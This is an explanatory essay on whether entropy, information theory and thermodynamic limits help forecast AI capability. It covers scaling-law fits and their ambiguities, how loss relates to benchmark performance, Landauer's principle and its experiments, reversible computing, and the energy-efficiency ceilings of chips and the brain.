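# Do thermodynamic and information-theoretic accounts of intelligence predict AI capability?

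## Entropy, information and what counts as a prediction

Thermodynamic and information-theoretic accounts of intelligence describe learning systems using concepts from the physics of heat and the mathematics of communication, such as entropy, free energy, temperature, compression and bits. Researchers now apply both to large language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly because engineers train these networks by minimising cross-entropy, a quantity from information theory. Some of the resulting claims are physics, some are theorems, and some are little more than borrowed vocabulary. An account is useful for forecasting AI if it implies, in advance, anything about how capable these systems will become and how soon.

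A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on its parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers. During pretraining, an algorithm runs the model on a very large body of text and makes small changes to the parameters so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities.

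### Two quantities with one formula

A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules. Nobody can track them, so physicists describe the air by a few large-scale properties such as temperature, volume and pressure. They call such a description a macrostate. A microstate, as the university lecture *Boltzmann Entropy, Gibbs Entropy, Shannon Information* defines it, specifies the position and momentum of every particle. An enormous number of microstates fit any one macrostate, and thermodynamic entropy measures how many. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula is $S = k_B \ln W$, where $W$ is the number of microstates and $k_B$, Boltzmann's constant, is about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. If some microstates are likelier than others, physicists use the more general form due to J. Willard Gibbs:

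$$S = -k_B \sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of microstate $i$. A gas spreads through its container because there are far more microstates in which it is spread out than in which it is all in one corner.

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, reached the same expression from a different problem: how many binary digits it takes to transmit the output of a source of messages. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, asked for a measure of uncertainty that changes smoothly with the probabilities, grows with the number of equally likely options, and adds up properly if someone splits one choice into two successive ones. Only one form satisfies all of this:

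$$H = -K \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The constant $K$ only sets the unit, which is the bit when $K = 1$ and logarithms are to base 2. Shannon noted the match with statistical mechanics, and added that the axioms were there mainly to make the definition plausible and that its real justification was its usefulness. For long messages of $n$ symbols from a source with entropy $H$ per symbol, almost all the probability falls on about $2^{nH}$ typical messages, each with probability near $2^{-nH}$. About $nH$ bits are therefore enough to number them, and no code does better on average. When symbols depend on earlier ones, as letters in English do, $H$ is the entropy rate, the entropy per symbol that remains once all earlier symbols are known.

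If the $p_i$ are the probabilities of physical microstates, thermodynamic entropy and Shannon entropy differ only by a conversion factor, $k_B \ln 2$, or about 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin for each bit. Weaver (1949) traced the link to Boltzmann's remark in 1894 that entropy is related to "missing information", the alternatives that remain possible after one has recorded everything observable at large scale. The encyclopedia article *Information Theory* recounts how the physicist Edwin Jaynes later derived the probability distributions of statistical mechanics by maximising Shannon entropy. So one can reasonably treat thermodynamic entropy as the Shannon entropy of a physical system's microstate.

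Not every Shannon entropy is a thermodynamic entropy. A probability distribution over sentences, for example, is not a distribution over the positions of molecules. A gigabyte of random data has a Shannon entropy of eight billion bits, which converts to about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per kelvin. A gram of silicon at room temperature has a thermodynamic entropy of roughly 0.7 joules per kelvin, some nine trillion times as much. The second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of an isolated system does not fall, depends on how particles move. It does not follow from the formula $-\sum p \log p$, which does not by itself make the entropy of a text, or of a model's predictions, rise or fall over time.

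Shannon also set meaning aside from the start, calling it "irrelevant to the engineering problem". A proof and a string of gibberish carry the same number of bits if they are equally probable. Any account of intelligence based on Shannon's measure therefore has to add meaning back.

### A biased coin and a wrong model

Take a coin that lands heads three times in four. Its Shannon entropy is

$$H = -\tfrac{3}{4}\log_2 \tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{1}{4}\log_2 \tfrac{1}{4} \approx 0.811 \text{ bits per toss.}$$

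A long run of tosses therefore fits into about 811 binary digits per thousand tosses if the tosses are encoded in long groups. A simple code for groups of two uses 0 for two heads, 10 for heads then tails, 110 for tails then heads, and 111 for two tails. The most common pair gets the shortest codeword, and the average is 0.844 digits per toss. Longer groups can bring the average as close to 0.811 as one likes, but never below it.

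Now suppose that a model assigns heads a probability of one half. The surprise of an outcome is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, which here is 1 bit for either outcome. The cross-entropy is the average surprise, weighted by the true probabilities: $-\sum p \log_2 q$, with $p$ for the true probabilities and $q$ for the model's. Here it is also 1 bit. The excess over the coin's own entropy, 0.189 bits, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum p \log_2 (p/q)$. It measures the average extra code length needed when the code is based on the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities are correct. An overconfident model can do worse than one that assigns equal probabilities. A model that gives heads 99 per cent has a cross-entropy of 1.67 bits, because tails, which comes up in one toss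 in four on average, has a surprise of 6.6 bits.

Mutual information measures how much one thing helps to predict another. Suppose the bias arises because somebody picks at random between a fair coin and a two-headed one before each toss. Heads still come up three times in four, so the entropy of the tosses is still 0.811 bits. But an observer who sees which coin was picked faces one bit of uncertainty when it is fair and none when it is two-headed, for an average of 0.5 bits. The difference, 0.311 bits, is the mutual information between the choice of coin and the outcome. The 0.811 bits is a real floor for someone who sees only the tosses, but the floor is lower for someone who also sees the coin, so an entropy limits prediction only relative to the information the predictor has.

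For a language model, the outcomes are tokens instead of tosses. The cross-entropy loss (hereafter "loss") is the average surprise of the next token under the model. Practitioners use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Loss equals the entropy rate of the source plus a KL divergence, so no model's average loss can go below that entropy rate. Engineers can measure this sum but can't separate it into its two parts, because nobody knows the true probabilities of text.

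### The scaling law

One way to guess at the parts is to train many models and see where their losses seem to be heading. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and proposed that the final loss follows

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

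$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which remains as both grow without limit. $A/N^\alpha$ is the loss added by the model's finite size, and $B/D^\beta$ is the loss added by finite training data. $A$ and $B$ set how large these added losses are, and the scaling exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. All five constants come from fitting the curve to the data. This is the "Chinchilla" scaling law, named after the 70-billion-parameter model that the team built to test it.

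The first published constants were somewhat inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and refitted the formula. The original optimisation had stopped too early because the program averaged errors instead of summing them, and rounding in the original paper made the constants less accurate still. The original paper also reported confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required around 600,000 training runs.

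| | $E$ | $A$ | $\alpha$ | $B$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2085.4 | 0.366 |

Putting Chinchilla's own numbers into the corrected formula (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) gives 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075, or about 1.97 nats per token. Because the exponents are small, the loss falls slowly with scale. Halving the size term takes a model about seven times larger. The original constants give a similar loss for the same model, 1.92, but they put the remaining distance to the floor at 0.23 nats rather than 0.16, which is almost 50% more.

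Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted the fitted constant $E$, writing that it "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". This is hard to check against a separate measurement because estimates of the entropy of language converge extremely slowly, as *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes. Including a floor like $E$ can still improve predictions. In a test in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a power law with no floor, fitted to small models, underpredicted the loss of a 12-billion-parameter model by half a nat. Adding a floor cut the average error on the larger models from 22 to 6 per cent.

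### Physics, identity and analogy

The vocabulary of heat and information attaches to AI in three different ways, and a lot of bad argument comes from sliding between them.

Some claims apply thermodynamics to the chip as a physical object. Erasing one bit at temperature $T$ releases at least $k_B T \ln 2$ of heat (Landauer's principle), whatever the bit represents. Such claims concern measurable amounts of heat, so a sensitive enough calorimeter could refute them. But they hold equally for a chip running a champion chess program and a chip playing random moves, so they need further assumptions to bear on intelligence.

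Experiments can neither support nor refute a mathematical identity, such as the one between loss and code length. A model with a loss of 1.97 nats per token, coupled to a suitable encoder, compresses the text to almost exactly 1.97 nats per token. This identity lets us apply theorems about codes to models. It makes a better predictor a better compressor by definition, but it doesn't show that a better compressor is more intelligent, which is a claim about the world and needs evidence.

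Some accounts use thermodynamics only as an analogy. People say that training "cools" a network because its parameters move around a lot early on and settle later, much as atoms do in a cooling metal. The "temperature" here is a ratio of training settings and is unrelated to the machine's physical temperature. Such an analogy can still be useful by suggesting what to measure, but any support for it then comes from the measurements, not the original physics.

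### What a framing can deliver

The best thing a framing can deliver is a parameter-free prediction, meaning a number derived from separately measured quantities with nothing adjusted to fit the result. Deep learning has a few, and one concerns gradient descent, which trains a network by moving its parameters a little way downhill on the loss at each step. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far they move. In a direction where the loss has curvature $\lambda$, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda$, so once $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, each step lands farther from the minimum than it started. This derivation gives a threshold of $2/\eta$, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which the largest curvature rises during training and then hovers at or just above that value, across three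 architectures and a range of learning rates. The rise is still unexplained in realistic networks, and the prediction has no bearing on how capable a network will be.

A fitted law that extrapolates is a weaker kind of prediction because someone had to tune its constants, but it can be very useful. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a scaling law to small models of particle-collision data, then used it to predict the losses of five larger models trained with up to 113 times the largest compute in the fit. The predicted losses were all within 0.7 per cent of the measured ones.

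Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, report a worrying result that weighs against that success. They took four sets of training runs from the literature, fitted the Chinchilla formula by the standard procedure, and then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute used, these alternatives gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by factors of between 14 and 146. Poor optimisation explains some of this spread, since the standard procedure often misses the best fit, but better optimisation does not always remove it. On synthetic data, two fits with errors within one per cent of the minimum still gave estimates that differed by a factor of 75.

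These findings are compatible because the loss curve is nearly flat at Chinchilla's scale. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, a one per cent error in the loss there corresponds to about a factor of two in compute, and the factor grows as the loss nears its floor. A law can therefore be excellent at forecasting loss from compute but poor at forecasting compute from loss. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) also points out that uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast's range with every further order of magnitude of extrapolation, and that a change of data or training method can alter the curve itself.

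How useful a limit is depends on its slack, the ratio between the limit and present practice. The two-toss code above uses 0.844 digits against a limit of 0.811. Because the slack is so small, the limit is almost exactly how well the best possible coder will ever do. Landauer's limit is equally true, but it lies orders of magnitude below the energy that present chips use, so it rules out almost nothing that an engineer might try in the coming years.

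The weakest accounts only redescribe results. If a network's loss falls, a commentator can say that the network has shed entropy, and if the loss stalls, that it has reached equilibrium. Both descriptions may be apt, but neither is a prediction, because the same vocabulary can describe any outcome.

### Loss, compute and capability

Even a good forecast may be about the wrong quantity. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, roughly $6ND$ for a standard language model, and it depends on money, chips and electricity. Loss depends on compute, on how engineers divide it between $N$ and $D$, and on the data. Capability is what the system can do on tasks that people care about. The scaling law relates only compute and loss, applies only to pretraining, and contains no dates. Predicting timing therefore requires a separate forecast of compute, while predicting capability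 requires a separate link from loss to tasks.

Chinchilla shows that compute, loss and capability can be only loosely related. DeepMind trained it with about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Under the corrected formula, Gopher's loss is 2.00 and Chinchilla's is 1.97, a difference of just over one per cent. Yet Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

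Steady improvement in per-token accuracy can look like a sudden leap in task performance, partly because the probabilities of getting each token right multiply. If a task needs ten correct tokens in a row, a model that gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, independently, solves the task 11 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per token, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) fits MMLU scores with an S-shaped function of loss, flat at both ends and steep in the middle, but acknowledges that loss may not be what we care about.

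Findings vary on how well loss predicts capability in practice, and much seems to depend on the data. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published results and found that task performance followed a simple linear trend, after suitable transformation, in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently minor changes to the experimental set-up could change the trend completely. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that models trained with the same compute on different data performed differently on the same tasks. By contrast, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that models trained repeatedly on the same text and models trained on paraphrases of it fell on a single curve when task performance was plotted against loss on held-out text. A review, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), offers what looks like the right way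 to reconcile these results. It cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which loss tracked capability across changes of scale, architecture and even tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, as long as the pretraining data stayed fixed. Loss is therefore a decent guide to capability when the pretraining data stay the same but an unreliable one when they change, which is a problem for long-range forecasting because laboratories keep changing their data.

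In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis, that loss falls as a power law in compute, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities appear as loss falls. A flattening loss curve would refute the weak version. Nothing could refute the strong version as its proponents usually state it, because they name no ability and no scale in advance. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the weak version "empirically uninteresting" on its own, which seems harsh given how much engineering relies on it. Their complaint about the strong version is fair, but forecasters can address it by naming a benchmark, a score and an amount of compute before the training run begins.

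### Shannon's warning and the case for a physics of learning

Worries about applying information theory too loosely are nearly as old as the theory itself. By the mid-1950s researchers were using it in biology, psychology, economics and the theory of organisation. Shannon, its founder, wrote in a one-page editorial, *The Bandwagon* (1956), that the subject had perhaps swollen beyond its actual accomplishments, and that a few exciting words such as information, entropy and redundancy would not solve everybody's problems. The core of the theory is a deductive branch of mathematics, and applying it elsewhere is "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain" but a slow process of hypothesis and experiment. Shannon argued that if a human being sometimes acts like an ideal decoder, that is an experimental fact, not a mathematical one, and must be tested under many conditions.

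Looking back in *The Early Days of Information Theory* (1973), the engineer J. R. Pierce agreed. He judged that many of those who first talked or wrote about the theory had not understood it, and that most papers published on it through 1950 were irrelevant to Shannon's work. But Shannon expected many of the concepts to prove useful in other fields and thought some results were already quite promising, so people who quote his editorial as a flat prohibition misread it.

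Simon and colleagues make the fullest case for optimism. They argue that a mathematical theory of how networks train, which they call "learning mechanics", is emerging. They compare scaling laws to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which people found by measurement long before anyone could derive them. Neural networks are also unusually easy to study, since an experimenter can record every parameter at every step and repeat the experiment cheaply. Some theory is already useful. An analysis of infinitely wide networks led to rules for adjusting training settings with network size, so engineers can tune a small model and carry the settings over to a large one. Simon and colleagues answer the objection that decades of effort have produced no theory by saying that the phenomena worth explaining are recent and that major sciences usually take decades to develop.

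They think the information-theoretic view is probably right that learning is some kind of compression, but they find it lacks an account of how architecture and training carry out the compression and what makes it succeed or fail.

Lauren Greenspan, a physicist who works on AI safety, is more guarded. *Is AI Physical?* (Greenspan, 2025) leaves open whether insights from physics are fundamental to AI or just "convenient metaphors and mathematical happenstance". It cautions that physicists tend to overvalue simplicity, that web text is messy, and that the parts of the physics approach that work may turn out to be computer science. Greenspan would most like AI research to adopt physicists' way of thinking, including their feel for approximation and scale and their close coupling of theory and experiment. A historical example in the essay suggests that fit alone is not enough to judge a theory.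 Ptolemy's epicycles predicted the planets as well as Kepler's ellipses did, but only the ellipses survived the arrival of Newtonian gravity.

All of this is consistent with what Shannon asked for, since the optimists also want falsifiable numbers. Simon and colleagues write that calculating the exponents from first principles, before anyone has fitted a curve, would be a decisive test of any theory of scaling laws. They acknowledge that no framework can yet do this robustly across realistic settings.

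## The energy cost of computing and the room left in hardware

The most direct link between thermodynamics and AI is the heat that computer chips give off. In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed a minimum amount of heat that erasing a bit must release. Experiments support this limit, but a leading AI chip uses hundreds of millions of times as much energy for each arithmetic operation. Forecasts based on ordinary sources of waste, such as the energy needed to charge a chip's wires, are therefore more informative than forecasts based on Landauer's limit.

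### Erasing one bit

A box at temperature $T$, divided in half by a removable partition, can store one bit in the position of a single gas molecule, with left for 0 and right for 1. Erasing the bit means putting the molecule on the left by a procedure that works the same way whichever side it started on. *The physics of forgetting* describes the standard procedure, which is to remove the partition so that the molecule can move through the whole box, then slowly push a piston in from the right until only the left half remains.

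The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so pushing takes work. In a volume $V$ a single molecule exerts an average pressure of $k_B T / V$, and halving the volume therefore takes

$$W = \int_{V/2}^{V} \frac{k_B T}{V'}\, dV' = k_B T \ln 2$$

The molecule's average energy depends only on the temperature, which has not changed, so all of this work ends up as heat in the surroundings. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the heat is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

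This is the work that one procedure takes, but the second law implies that no other procedure takes less on average. Suppose the molecule starts loose in the box. Inserting the partition traps it on one side, and a separate one-bit memory records which side. Anyone who knows the side can let the molecule push a piston into the empty half, which yields $k_B T \ln 2$ of work and draws the same amount of heat from the surroundings. The box is then back in its starting state, but the memory still holds a bit. If measuring the molecule took no work and erasing the memory took less than $k_B T \ln 2$, the full cycle would turn heat at a single temperature into work with no other effect, which the second law forbids. Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's, argued that measurement can in principle take no work, so erasure must take at least $k_B T \ln 2$ on average.

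The argument assumes the second law, so it is hardly independent evidence for that law. In *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon*, Bennett considers this the objection with the most merit. The objection matters to philosophers who want to know why the second law holds, but a forecaster can take the law for granted.

Nobody tested Landauer's principle directly for about fifty years because the heat involved is so small. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, got round this by calculating the work from a particle's movements. They tracked a 200-nanometre bead in water with a camera and adjusted the voltages around it every 10 milliseconds, so that the bead behaved as if it sat in one of two valleys with a hill between them. To erase the bit, they lowered the hill, tilted the landscape to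 the right, raised the hill again and removed the tilt. When they extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles, the average work was 0.71 ± 0.03 $k_B T$, against a predicted 0.693, which has no free parameters. A control without the tilt, which left the bead on a random side and so erased nothing, took only 0.05 ± 0.03 $k_B T$. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, likewise found that the heat levels off at Landauer's value as the cycle gets longer.

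Some individual runs used less energy than the limit, which applies only to the average. Faster cycles used more energy. The curve that Jun and colleagues fitted gives about 2.1 $k_B T$ for a 15-second cycle, three times the limit, and a computer's cycles are far shorter than that.

### Norton's objection

John Norton, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks that the usual derivations leave out the largest cost. Molecular processes run backwards as well as forwards, and only an increase in entropy makes the forward direction likelier. Norton (2025), in *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure*, uses Boltzmann's relation between entropy and probability:

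$$\frac{P_{\text{finished}}}{P_{\text{unfinished}}} = e^{\Delta S / k_B}$$

If an erasure creates only Landauer's figure of $k_B \ln 2$ of entropy, the odds that it has finished rather than slipped back are two to one. Odds of 20 to 1 require about 3 $k_B$, over four times as much. By the same formula, odds of 10¹⁵ to 1 would require about 35 $k_B$, or fifty times Landauer's figure.

Norton also denies that ignorance about a bit counts as thermodynamic entropy. On the usual view, a bit that is 0 three times in four should take less energy to erase than one equally likely to be 0 or 1, because its Shannon entropy is only 0.811 bits. Norton knows of no procedure that saves this energy while treating both states alike and leaving no trace of the original state in the surroundings.

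The philosopher Wayne Myrvold had already answered the point about fluctuations. Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, proves a version of Landauer's principle that takes fluctuations into account. Suppose that one procedure resets any of $n$ distinguishable states to the same final state, and that $\delta_i$ is the entropy it creates, on average, when it starts from state $i$. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\delta_i / k_B} \le 1$$

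With two states, a procedure can produce less than $k_B \ln 2$ of entropy for one state only if it produces more than that for the other, because the unweighted average over the two is always at least $k_B \ln 2$. For example, if the partition leaves nine tenths of the box on the left, removing it produces 0.105 $k_B$ of entropy when the molecule is on the left and 2.30 $k_B$ when it is on the right. Myrvold also argues that a sufficiently slow process can bring the average arbitrarily close to this limit, even if single runs vary widely.

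Much of the disagreement seems to be about what to count. Myrvold takes the moving walls and fields as given and leaves out the machinery that drives them, much as Jun and colleagues left out their camera and computer. Norton wants to count the entropy of the whole process, including the machinery. But Norton's analysis also gives a minimum of $k_B \ln 2$ for an erasure that leaves no trace, so if Norton is right, the practical minimum is higher than Landauer's. Norton adds that the extra entropy soon becomes negligible above molecular scales, which suggests that one large power supply driving billions of bits might add very little entropy per bit.

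### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies to losing information, and a computation does not have to lose any. An AND gate takes two bits and returns one, so the inputs cannot always be worked out from the output. A reversible gate returns enough bits to recover its inputs. Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can run reversibly. The machine keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to clear its workspace without erasing anything. Frank (2019), in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle*, argues that reversible computing allows potentially unlimited improvements in efficiency. Frank also makes the principle more precise. Discarding a bit raises total entropy if the bit is correlated with others the machine has kept, because the surroundings scramble the correlation beyond recovery. Moving a purely random bit out of memory and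 into the surroundings need not raise total entropy.

Using less energy mostly means computing more slowly. A conventional chip switches a wire abruptly to full voltage and wastes the energy as heat. An "adiabatic" circuit raises and lowers the voltage gradually and recovers much of the energy, wasting less the slower it goes. *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* describes another tradeoff, independent of switching speed, in which getting closer to the minimum number of erasures takes more and more computing steps. Slower switching also saves energy only up to a point, because transistors leak. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) puts the best switching time near the geometric mean of the circuit's settling time and leakage time. The lowest achievable share of wasted energy is proportional to the square root of the ratio of settling time to leakage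 time, so reducing that share tenfold requires reducing the ratio a hundredfold.

Energy savings in real circuits have been modest. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) cites measurements in which older adiabatic circuits cut energy use by about a factor of five. More recently, Vaire Computing, a London company where Frank now works, built a test chip called Ice River that combines reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recycles energy. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, it used around 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Outside engineers called this exciting but expected the technology to take a long time to become mainstream.

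Hannah Earley, a cofounder of Vaire, explained the commercial case to the science site FirstPrinciples. Halving a chip's clock speed cuts its power to a quarter, because each operation uses half the energy and there are half as many operations per second. Two slow chips then do the work of one fast chip on half the power. By the same reasoning, cutting the power a hundredfold for the same work takes a hundred times as many chips.

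### The ceiling for conventional chips

Nearly all AI runs on CMOS chips, the standard silicon technology, which dissipate the energy used in each operation. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the maximum energy efficiency of these chips in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. They considered four-bit arithmetic, the lowest precision that seemed realistic for training neural networks, and estimated the smallest plausible energy loss from each source.

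Landauer's limit applies to the switching of transistors. A transistor that stored a bit with an energy of only $k_B T \ln 2$ would constantly lose it to thermal noise, so Ho and colleagues allow ten to a hundred times more for reliability. (They give $k_B T \ln 2$ as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is actually the value of $k_B T$, but the error is tiny compared with the other uncertainties.) A very simple four-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in any one operation. Real chips need much more circuitry for control. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, while a 16-bit multiplier alone might need around 4,800.

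Wires probably waste more energy than transistors do in present chips. Each signal charges or discharges a wire, which takes energy proportional to the wire's capacitance and to the square of the voltage. Capacitance per centimetre has hardly changed in fifteen years. Shorter wires and lower voltages could both reduce the energy used, but below about 0.1 volts, "on" and "off" are too hard to distinguish reliably for the chip to be practical.

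Transistors also leak a little current when idle. With older designs, 80 billion transistors would lose about 520 watts this way, nearly as much as an H100 uses in total. Newer three-dimensional transistors cut this to about a hundredth of a watt, so Ho and colleagues leave leakage out.

| Source of loss | Assumptions for the best possible chip | Four-bit operations per joule, if this were the only loss |
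|---|---|---|
| Switching transistors | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J per switch; 30 to 3,000 switches per operation | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ to 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Charging wires | 0.2 to 2 pF per cm; 12.5 to 190 nm per wire; 30 to 3,000 wires per operation; 0.1 to 0.6 V | 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Leakage | Three-dimensional transistors | Negligible |

The wire range in the table comes from multiplying out the listed assumptions. The paper gives 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸, which appears to be an arithmetic error. Ho and colleagues then drew random values from all these ranges and added the two losses. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of a factor of five either way.

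The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule at 16-bit precision. Multiplying 16-bit numbers takes about sixteen times as much circuitry as multiplying 4-bit numbers, so the ceiling at 16 bits is about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, 207 times what the H100 achieves. In a summary for Epoch AI, the research organisation where they worked, Ho and colleagues give a range of 50 to 1,000 times for the possible improvement.

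This forecast is useful because chips could use up the remaining room for improvement within a few decades. They cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of graphics processors. At that pace, a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years from 2023, and their range corresponds to 15 to 27 years. Progress would presumably slow before then. Even a chip at the ceiling would use about 74,000 times $k_B T \ln 2$ for each four-bit operation, so reliability, wiring and control circuitry stop conventional chips far above Landauer's limit.

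A year of the world's primary energy, used to run chips at the 16-bit ceiling, would power about 10³⁵ operations, ten billion times the computation that trained GPT-4, so the ceiling doesn't imply that AI training will run out of energy soon. Developers would run out of money much earlier. An H100 cost around $30,000 in 2023, while five years of electricity to run it cost about $3,000. This weakens the economic case for reversible computing. By Earley's arithmetic, if reversible chips cost as much as ordinary ones, a buyer would spend another $30,000 on a second chip to save about $1,500 of electricity. That makes sense only if chips become much cheaper relative to power, or if data centres can't get any more power.

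### From today's chips to Landauer's limit

Ho and colleagues exclude optical, analogue and reversible designs, any of which might beat their ceiling. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought published as a rough note, estimates the maximum energy efficiency of any irreversible chip design. At room temperature, Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two of them and returns one, so it loses at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. This gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 performed about 10¹³, which leaves room for improvement by a factor of three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

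Chips have become more efficient since then, but the gap is still large. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, chips at the end of 2026 would perform about 1.6 × 10¹³ operations per joule, and the gap would be 6.3 orders of magnitude. Even chips five times more efficient than this would leave a gap of more than five orders of magnitude. At the historical pace, closing the original gap would take nearly sixty years.

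Forethought's ceiling looks too high. Forethought assumes that each erasure takes exactly $k_B T \ln 2$ of energy, while Ho and colleagues think that reliability requires ten to a hundred times more. That alone would lower the ceiling by one or two orders of magnitude.

The figure of 10 erasures is also optimistic, because it includes little more than the difference in information between an operation's input and output. A conventional multiplier also discards information at many of its internal gates. Getting down to 10 would require making most of that internal logic reversible, which would make it slower.

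Hardly any device has come near the limit outside experiments on single particles. In 2026 physicists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem estimated that a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor could serve as a memory bit at about five times Landauer's limit. According to TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, they reached this figure partly by simulation and did not measure an actual erasure, and one of the paper's three reviewers opposed the final version. The device works at 4.2 kelvin, where the limit is about 70 times lower than at room temperature. Even an ideal refrigerator would use enough energy to cancel that advantage, bringing the total to about five times the room-temperature limit, and real refrigerators use more.

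Chips are only one part of Forethought's forecast, which measures progress in "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for how well software uses it. Forethought allows about 6 orders of magnitude for chip technology, 5 for making more chips and powering them with energy captured on Earth, and 12 for software. The software figure is the largest, and it rests on judgements about learning algorithms, not on thermodynamics. Forethought estimates that a human learns from about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime and that GPT-6, then hypothetical, would take 10²⁹, a gap of 5 orders. It adds 4 to 10 more because people learn from poor data and because evolution had to work within biological constraints, which gives a range of 9 to 15 with a midpoint of 12.

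### The dispute over the brain

Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI, has used physical limits to argue against a rapid takeoff, in which an AI improves itself to far beyond human ability in a short time. Cannell's essay on brain efficiency prompted a long argument on the forum LessWrong, much of it under a post called *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. Cannell claims that reliable, fast computation requires many times the energy of Landauer's limit, that moving signals takes even more, and that reversible computers would be too large, slow and error-prone to be practical. On this view, the brain is close to the best that any practical 10-watt computer could be, and chips are approaching the same limit.

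Cannell claims to have weakened the case for a rapid takeoff made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, but not to have ruled one out. If the brain is efficient, then evolution produces better designs than Yudkowsky supposes. Because evolution shaped the brain's learning algorithms as well as its hardware, Cannell also expects less room for huge gains from software.

One critic doubted that a synapse could operate within even three orders of magnitude of the physical limit. Transmitting a signal across it takes thousands of neurotransmitter molecules and thousands of ions, which the cell then has to pump back, and every step is irreversible. Cannell replied that a synapse does far more than process one bit. It stores a connection strength, multiplies the incoming signal by it and updates it, and analogue multiplication needs many charge carriers to rise above the noise. The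 critic answered that this did not explain why the brain needs ten-thousand-fold redundancy.

A rough calculation suggests that both sides are partly right. If a human brain performs Forethought's figure of 10²⁴ operations over thirty years on 10 watts, it manages about 10¹⁴ operations per joule. That is about 70 times the efficiency of an H100. It is 3 to 50 times below the ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimate for conventional chips, depending on the assumed precision, and 300,000 times below Forethought's ceiling. So the brain may well be near the frontier for devices that engineers know how to build, but far from the thermodynamic limit. The number of operations the brain performs is very uncertain, however.

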